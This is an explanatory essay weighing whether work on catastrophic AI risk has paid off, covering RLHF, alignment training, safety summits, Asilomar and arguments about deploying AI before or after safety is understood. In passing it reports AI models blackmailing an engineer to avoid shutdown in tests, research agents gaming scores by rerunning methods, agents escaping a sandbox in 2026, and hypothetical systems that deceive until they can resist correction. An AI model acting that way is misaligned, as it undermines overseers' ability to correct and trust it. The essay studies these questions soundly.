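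A critic who debated this with Christiano in the comments on his post was not convinced, and pointed out that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF training between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and many of the same people worked there. Schulman was also partly motivated by safety, so he is a poor example of what a purely commercial engineer would have done.

Both are probably partly right. A company selling a chatbot has good reason to learn which answers people like, and at least one would very likely have tried the method within a decade. But the critic's point about the other labs suggests that companies were slow to respond to commercial demand, even with billions of dollars at stake. People who worried about catastrophe seem to have made the method available sooner, perhaps by a year or two. That contributed to better tools, though less than inventing something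 nobody else would have found.

### Did it bring the danger closer?

Some people who fear AI think this contribution is harmful. They argue that when alignment research makes AI more useful, it also makes it more profitable, so companies invest more and reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Christiano's critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

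Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" at the time. He thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. In his view, it mattered more that ChatGPT spoke directly to ordinary users, that anyone could easily try it, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought people would have found out soon anyway. He also argued that a slower start might lead to a more sudden jump later, and that most useful safety research has to wait for systems advanced enough to show the problems.

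The two disagreed less once they compared numbers. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic guessed eight to 16 weeks, and also worried that Google and Microsoft were now racing each other. Christiano later estimated that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Neither had a way to check these guesses.

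Some evidence suggests that Christiano underrated his own method. In the InstructGPT experiments, contractors preferred the fully trained model to one trained only to imitate good answers 73 per cent of the time. His critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic called it "economically unviable". That example supports the critic only if an outside observer was right to guess that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF.

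Christiano's defence of RLHF complicates its use as evidence that the practical benefits of risk research justify the effort. If RLHF made little difference to the product, it did little to speed up the danger but also little for users. Huang and other builders have reason to be grateful for it if it made a large difference, but people who fear extinction then have more reason to regret it. The InstructGPT results make a large difference more likely, at least for the quality of the product. The effect on the speed of the whole field could still be small, because many other things also drew money into AI.

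### Alignment training in 2026

By 2026 companies wanted their models to carry out long tasks with email, code and other software, and an assistant with that access can do more damage than one that only talks. Anthropic had found that in fictional ethical dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this behavior and a way to prevent it. The team included Jan Leike, who had worked on both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, and Hubinger.

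Anthropic researchers concluded that nearly all of the safety training for their Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chat. In situations this training didn't cover, the models seemed to fall back on what they had learned from internet text, including science fiction about treacherous machines. The models misbehaved more often when the AI in the test wasn't named Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting the temptation to misbehave in dilemmas similar to those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A very different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, worked at least as well with about a tenth as much text. In a separate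 experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act, and the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

Training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so a company that relied on the test would have wrongly believed it had solved the problem. The model trained on giving advice did better in the audits as well as on the test.

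Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December. Lindsey said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found a way to do better, but they tested it on older models and largely in invented situations, so Lindsey's later and broader judgement should carry more weight. Training that generalizes poorly may be good enough for a product, since a company can find the common failures and train them away one after another. It is much less useful against rare failures that nobody has thought to test for, which matter most for existential risk.

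Lindsey's team used to work mainly towards a complete understanding of how neural networks operate, but it now favours research that should help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so engineers can no longer count on reading it to catch misbehaviour. Another is that the team has to explain why Claude did things it shouldn't have done, which a programmer debugging an unreliable assistant would also want to know.

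#### Machines that do the research

AI tools have also begun to help research on catastrophic risk. *Alignment is not solved* describes how, during 2025, Claude went from writing little of the Anthropic alignment team's research code to writing almost all of it. The people who build these tools can fairly claim some credit, because safety researchers now get more done with better AI.

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, went further by having AI agents do the research. The researchers chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception, flattery and hiding uncertainty. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and trying them on a small open model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. The agents could see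 their scores on three to five tests but not the test questions, and they didn't know there was a further test.

On all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and it kept working on larger models. Twenty-eight safety researchers also took up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score,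 but none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

The fixes probably made the models a little worse at following instructions, although Anthropic's summary says they did not degrade the models' capabilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, but they used so few questions that the check could miss a drop of around ten points. Knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight of the ten cases. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten. In five of them the fall was 9.5 to 12 points, and users would notice a loss of ten points. No single fall was large enough to rule out chance. If the cases were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times, but they aren't quite independent because some used the same model.

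In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 examples, they brought its score in a behavioural audit to 65 per cent. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent. If such results hold up, the part of risk work that fixes known faults will soon need few of the engineers whom builders want back.

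The rest of the research may be harder to automate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. An agent can use a test score to check whether it has made a model less prone to flattery, but no test can yet show that a superhuman model is safe. People would have to judge the agents' arguments instead, and they might miss the same mistakes the agents missed.

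### Safety that comes free with capability

When research improves a safety score, a more capable model might have scored better anyway. Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and their colleagues examined this possibility in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined dozens of language models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely results on each of a range of safety tests correlated with that score.

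Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. Scores on a popular test of truthfulness, for example, mostly reflected how capable a model was. Measures of social bias, however, had little to do with capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. Ren and colleagues called presenting capability gains as progress in safety "safetywashing", and they urged researchers to concentrate on problems that capability doesn't solve.

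These results show that the builders are right that better AI is safer AI, but only for some faults. A safety researcher who works on one of those may be fixing a fault that the next model wouldn't have anyway. Other faults remain however good the model gets, so somebody has to work on them separately. With weapons, building a better tool makes the problem worse.

But a close correlation doesn't prove that safety training is useless. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on the same test of truthfulness, though it had the same design and was no larger. The 2026 experiments are also hard to dismiss as safetywashing. Chen and colleagues made models less deceptive and less prone to flattery while the models' general abilities mostly stayed level or slipped, so those gains can't have come from higher capability.

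### What Moonshot gave up

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot gave an unusually clear example of a conflict between safety and usefulness. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the new model's training data before publishing the model's weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can download the model and run it without supervision. Moonshot also trained a version with the material left in and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

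| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks, and put it behind a rival it would otherwise have beaten. They hurt some honest users, because security staff look for flaws in their own systems the same way attackers do. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of the cuts frank and unusual for a product launch. Moonshot also had a political reason to appear responsible, since the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

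The cuts appear to have made the model only slightly worse for everyone else. On a test of general coding work, the released model scored 65.7 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains over the previous Kimi in every domain. It doesn't give general coding scores for the version without the cuts, so the cuts may have lowered the released model's score by a point or two there too.

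The safety gain was modest too. Even after the cuts, the new model solved well over twice as many hacking tasks as its predecessor, and people who download it can try to train the removed skills back in. Moonshot had set out to build a model that was better at programming, and most of the extra hacking ability came with that improvement.

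## What have conferences and books about the risk achieved?

The effects of conferences and books are harder to measure than those of a training method, because the only evidence is what happened afterwards, and some of that would have happened anyway. The builders' complaint also fits this part of risk work best, since their argument gives no reason to cut technical research. People who defend such conferences often cite the 1975 Asilomar meeting in California, where biologists discussed dangers from recombinant DNA that nobody had yet observed.

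### What the biologists did in 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. They hoped to use it to study genes and disease, but some feared that new genes might make a harmless laboratory bacterium dangerous. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that many of the experimenters were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists in managing biological risks.

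In a 1974 letter published in Science and Nature, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to postpone the experiments that worried it most, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from tumour viruses. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, the letter grew out of a 1973 conference whose participants had decided to take their concerns to the public. Researchers seem to have kept to the pause, although it was voluntary.

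Some biologists complained even then that precautions would hold back useful research. At an earlier meeting on tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale said they would inevitably mean fewer grants and slower progress towards controlling cancer. In a speech quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, he said, "It behooves us to accept some risk," and he was prepared to accept it even if five or ten people died. His argument resembles the claim that worry about existential risk from AI distracts from building better tools.

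The main meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists (Greenfieldboyce, 2025, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*). The only way to find out whether the experiments were dangerous was to do some. Philippe Kourilsky, who attended, asked how anyone could learn the truth "without taking a minimum of risk" (quoted in *Trust in Science*).

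The participants' solution was to plan containment into every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. Ordinary good laboratory practice was enough for the safest work. Riskier work needed safety cabinets or sealed rooms, and often weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments would have to wait. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* explains that the participants knew their first estimates of risk would be largely intuitive, so they expected to revise the containment levels as they learned more.

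In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned these recommendations into guidelines with four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4). Anyone it funded had to follow them. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that the European Molecular Biology Organization advised on guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. The feared germs did not appear, so the NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

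The precautions slowed some researchers down. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security British military laboratory, where the experiment failed. Genentech, a company founded two years earlier, produced human insulin first, using a gene that its partners had assembled chemically, which the guidelines restricted much less. The delay of months mattered a great deal to the Harvard team, but American regulators approved Genentech's insulin for patients in 1982, within eight years of the meeting.

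Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, tells people who use insulin to be grateful for both genetic engineering and Asilomar. The case for Asilomar is harder to establish, because it assumes that without the meeting, frightened politicians would have imposed something harsher. There is some evidence for this. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and Congress then debated a series of bills but passed none. Workable guidelines probably helped scientists argue against a law, but Congress might have lost interest anyway.

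#### What they left out

The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified food, wrote that the organisers of Asilomar excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, so that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". This narrow agenda may be why the participants could agree in four days. *Taking responsibility* argues that Asilomar's real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which protected their freedom in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them.

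Self-government by biologists did better than a treaty in one respect. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month later. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which was binding under international law, but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. The biologists had made no legally binding promise, but they depended on a funder that could check what they did.

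The largest difference from AI is that most of the biologists relied on public grants, so one agency could make their recommendations a condition of funding. Companies build the leading AI models with their own and their investors' money, and they work in several countries under different laws. Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that scientists should raise concerns early, because once company researchers dominate a field, "it will simply be too late".

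The biologists could also settle by experiment whether their work was safe. Each year without a new disease was evidence that the next similar experiment would be safe. Harmless results from one AI model are weaker evidence about its successor, which may be able to do things the first could not. Regulators who followed Asilomar's example for AI would therefore have trouble reaching the point at which they could safely relax their rules, as the NIH did.

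### Puerto Rico and the second Asilomar

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies together in Puerto Rico. It then published an open letter and a list of research priorities, which Stuart Russell and two others drafted. More than 5,000 people signed the letter, including researchers at Google DeepMind and Facebook, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford.

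Elon Musk attended and then gave $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". According to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the institute set aside $6 million of the gift for a first competition. With Open Philanthropy's help, the sum grew to about $7 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that by August the institute had chosen 37 teams to share it, which works out to about $190,000 a team.

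The Puerto Rico conference had a clearer effect than most conferences do. Within weeks, Elon Musk gave money for research, and he said that the researchers' letter had persuaded him. But he was already alarmed, having called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons the summer before, and he might have paid for something similar without the conference. Through the meeting, he found respectable scientists to fund at a time when few worked on the subject.

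It may also have helped bring in a more important donor. Open Philanthropy described the competition as an important step for a field that barely existed. Ten years later, its yearly commitments to AI safety were about 50 times as large as the whole 2015 round. Most of that growth must have other causes, such as ChatGPT, but Open Philanthropy had got to know the field while it was still small.

The same institute held a conference at Asilomar itself in January 2017, clearly with the biologists in mind. LeCun, Musk and Bostrom were among the guests, and the participants produced 23 principles for developing AI. One was that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in a resolution with no legal force.

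It is hard to name a laboratory that changed an experiment because of the 2017 Asilomar AI principles. The 1975 Asilomar recommendations on recombinant DNA specified what kind of room a biologist should work in, but the 2017 principles mostly described good intentions, and no funder made them a condition of its grants. In their 2026 letter, lab employees complained about roughly the kind of competition that the principle against cutting corners was meant to prevent.

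### The government summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and four more joined later, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models.)

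Much of this was already under way before the summits. The British government had set up the taskforce that became its institute several months before Bletchley. Seven companies had made safety pledges to the White House in July 2023, and companies began publishing risk plans that September. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted inspired the Seoul commitments. The summits probably spread existing ideas about testing and risk plans to governments and companies that would otherwise have waited.

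#### What the testing institutes do now

Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective and count similar bodies in ten other countries. Huang wants companies to do more of this kind of practical work, and developers who fix the flaws end up with better products.

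Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit the institute and the summit with an industry of British firms and think tanks that check AI systems, which they say has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. That is too much credit, because Faculty, one of the firms they mention, was in business years before the summit, and companies would be paying somebody to check their AI systems anyway.

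The institute's weakness is that it depends on permission, since British law does not oblige any company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported. The White House backed down after 17 days. The institute has not asked for stronger powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would work with developers on shared standards.

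In October, the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the company Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best about two-thirds. They usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Developers can work on this fault, which they might not have known about without the test.

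A US executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Developers who take part may have to give the government a model up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The secrecy is understandable when a test might teach people how to attack computers, but it means outsiders can't tell how well the system works.

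#### Which promises the companies kept

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments had published a plan. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had produced documents that METR did not count. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a plan.

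In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety plans against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step like pausing development, which commits them to very little. Their measures against loss of control were especially thin, consisting mostly of research still to be done.

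Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, an organisation that wants stricter risk management, and a young industry would compare badly with aviation whoever assessed it. But they also calculated that a company adopting its competitors' best practice on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could do much better using methods that already exist.

The earlier White House pledges did somewhat better on a different test. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had done what they promised. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI at 83 and Apple at 13. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. Some of them may have had good security but kept quiet about it, since describing defences in public can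 help thieves. No one was appointed to check, so the public cannot tell whether a company broke its promise or kept it secretly. The scores also do not show how much the pledges changed what companies did, because a company that sells software has its own reasons to test it.

The most important promise the companies made at Seoul was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Anthropic had already made a similar promise in its own policy, but dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's explanation that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had the highest score in Stelling's comparison, and if it would not make this commitment alone, the other companies are unlikely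 to.

The plans have had one lasting effect, however. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them when they wrote rules for frontier models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Legislators regulating a new technology need to know what is feasible, and a company can't easily call a practice impossible once it has published a plan to follow it.

#### Paris and New Delhi

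At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and called for building instead of hand-wringing. He also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors. Gebru has a similar suspicion about company leaders, but she is unlikely to share his wish for more building.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, which China signed. Three days after Vance's speech, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the American institute dropped "Safety" from its name that June. But the testing continued. Scale's partnership with the American institute, which led to the chemistry test, began in the same month as the speech.

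The AI summits were originally a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI (TIME, 2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) found that by the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the agenda had moved from safety to spreading and adopting the technology. Hundreds of thousands of people attended. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with no concrete commitments. The summit also brought what Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, called "a $200 billion boost".

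Within 27 months, the focus of the summits shifted from catastrophe to investment. That should reassure anyone who thinks that summits about risk keep governments from building. People who wanted the summits to produce binding rules have more reason to call them a waste of time.

The US government has since moved some way back towards safety. Companies signed voluntary standards at the White House in September 2026, and in October a new task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The summits deserve little credit for this change, which followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's computers. But the summits are part of the reason governments already had people who knew how to test a frontier model.

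### The books

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached people who could act on it. In a tweet that August, Musk recommended the book and compared AI with nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. That December, the two and several others founded OpenAI with $1 billion in pledges.

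Distrust of Google, the company most likely to build AI, was another reason. In an email to Musk that May, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory, the year before. So fear of what AI might do helped create a second company building it. In 2021 some of OpenAI's staff left, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic.

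The pattern is older than the book. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, helped run a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, used the 2010 meeting to reach the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) "than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

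Altman may have been teasing a critic, and he had a motive to present his company as the natural result of its opponents' ideas. Still, he was there when OpenAI began, and the dates and the email fit his account. This is the best-documented effect of these books and conferences, and it is the opposite of what Huang complains about. Warnings of extinction drew talented people and a great deal of money into making AI more capable, rather than scaring OpenAI's founders away from it.

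It is uncertain how much difference that made. Google's researchers invented the design behind today's language models in 2017, and a large company would presumably have scaled it up sooner or later. Christiano and his critic disagreed about whether ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by weeks or months. The founding of several rival laboratories should matter more than one product, because they now give their rivalry as the main reason for not slowing down. Some people who fear AI therefore have a stronger argument against the early warnings than AI's builders do.

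Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the institute Yudkowsky founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argued that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. They called for an international halt to its development, backed by controls on computing power, and made no exception for a more careful company to build it first. The book became a bestseller within days.

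The book's influence on politicians is harder to trace. Five weeks after it came out, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but both had been giving similar warnings since 2023. Bernie Sanders did not promise his bill until a year after the book came out, and he was responding to the resignation and warning of Coxon, an insider. Readers of the book may have found Coxon easier to believe.

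## Should safety be worked out before deployment at scale, or through use?

People who hold conferences or write books about a danger assume they can learn something useful before it appears. Many builders doubt this because, in their experience, engineers make a machine safe by watching it fail, as LeCun says they did with jet engines. Almost nobody holds either view in its extreme form. Companies test their models before release, and people who fear extinction expect some faults to show up only in use. The two sides disagree about how much a society should find out before a technology reaches very many users or takes over work that much else depends on, and about what the society loses by waiting.

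### Why act before a technology spreads

The simplest reason to work out safety before deployment is that some losses are permanent. Extinction is the extreme case, but smaller losses can be permanent too. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, even if it discovers the next day that the model helps people build weapons.

Research also takes time. Training with human feedback had obvious commercial value, yet it took five years to get from Christiano and colleagues' paper to ChatGPT. A way to control much stronger systems might take longer to develop, so researchers who start only when those systems arrive could finish too late.

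David Collingridge added a third reason in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with the motor car was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. When people later understood how cars polluted the air, they had already built suburbs where residents needed a car.

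People who want early rules for AI often quote Collingridge's point that technologies become hard to change. But early forecasts can miss the important problems, as the royal commission did when it worried about dust. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, and advised people to choose technologies and designs that they could still change easily after discovering a mistake. For AI, that might mean a hospital keeps enough trained staff to manage for a month without its new system, which it has good reason to do whatever it thinks about extinction.

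The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting can have a value of its own. They considered a piece of wild land that somebody could develop now or later, where development couldn't be undone. If people will know more next year about what the land is worth undeveloped, developing it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value. A simple comparison of expected benefits leaves this value out, so it favors developing now too much, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

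The argument for waiting works only if better information arrives during the wait. If people can find out what a technology does only by using it, a society that waits a year learns nothing in that time and loses a year's benefits.

### Why learn from use

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without proof that it will do no harm, which he called "trial without error". He preferred trial and error, in which people use a new thing on a small scale, notice what goes wrong and correct it. Nobody can predict most dangers, he argued, so a society that spends heavily on preventing the ones it imagines has less left to cope with the ones that come. He wanted society to build resilience, a general ability to recover from surprises. Resilience depends largely on wealth, he argued, so a rule that prevents a small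 danger can make people less safe if it also keeps them poorer.

Wildavsky accepted that prevention makes sense when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. His own method requires errors to be small enough to survive and visible enough to notice. Extinction fails the first requirement, and a misaligned system that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction would fail the second.

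AI companies have their own version of trial and error. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake text. It released larger versions over the next nine months while watching for misuse, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman made gradual release a general policy, arguing that people adapt better to a series of slightly stronger systems than to a sudden jump, and that OpenAI learns from each release.

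Gradual release is sensible as long as each model resembles the one before it, but it is less reassuring when a new model can do things its predecessor could not. A company also earns money from each release, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is learning from those releases or just selling a product. Gradual release also doesn't prevent harm that a model causes before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from their sandbox in 2026.

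*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest recent case for learning by use. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to rely on those products. The last step usually takes decades, because hospitals and banks have to change how they work and want reliable tools for anything important. They argue that an AI system would have to do well at less important work before anyone put it in charge of something that mattered, and that a machine that misunderstood its instructions as badly as the paperclip maximiser would fail long before it got that far. They therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience by strengthening existing defences against hackers and dangerous germs, collecting better evidence about what goes wrong, and avoiding rules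 that leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that hospitals adopt AI slowly, but chatbots spread faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, a record at the time, as the economist Joshua Gans (2024) notes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Narayanan and Kapoor would fairly reply that most of those people were trying it out, not depending on it. But someone can misuse a model without waiting for an institution to reorganise around it. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason not to worry about accidents at work than about weapons.

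A related argument is that AI endangers humanity only in combination with ordinary human failings, such as carelessness, greed and poor judgement. On this view, societies already have reason to restrain these failings, so they need not devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may have to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. If every possible mistake with AI counts as a human failing, the argument's premise is true by definition, but engineers can't use it to decide what to fix.

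### Would people see a catastrophe coming?

Learning about safety through use assumes that warnings will come in time. Richards and colleagues give the most detailed reasons for thinking they will. They argue that one species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that an AI currently can't do any of these by itself. Because people supply its electricity, chips and raw materials, they argue, a superintelligent machine would have as much reason to preserve people as people have to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

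An AI could do without people only if other machines ran the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, and robotics is developing much more slowly than software. Each large step towards such an economy would be visible and give people a chance to reconsider. So would giving an AI control of weapons of mass destruction or greatly expanding its energy supply, since "data centers do not build themselves". Richards and colleagues admit that an AI might manipulate people into helping it. They would deal with this by working on the manipulation that already happens, much as companies train staff to recognise fraudulent emails.

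Others have made the argument more briefly. Pinker advised against building an all-powerful doomsday computer. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn off an AI that was trying to exterminate them. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints come too late. Once a superintelligence exists, it could make money on financial markets, win people over with tailored messages and break into military networks. It could copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would do great damage.

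They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, but stopping there would require people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. Danger may be hard to recognise because new models have shown abilities their makers did not predict, and tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Agreement also looks difficult, since no leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

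Part of this reply assumes too much. Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence as better than people at almost everything, then infer that it would overcome any obstacle. But even a very persuasive machine would need years to get a chip factory built, even with willing workers. If it wanted to keep running after killing people, its dependence on them would probably slow it down.

But that protects people only from a machine that plans carefully for its own future. A less intelligent system with a badly chosen goal might destroy the people who keep it running, and a person who uses AI to design a virus doesn't need an automated economy. Richards and colleagues recognise the second danger when they say that flawed or misused AI could kill millions. But much of the concern about biological weapons involves a different route to catastrophe from the one their checkpoints follow.

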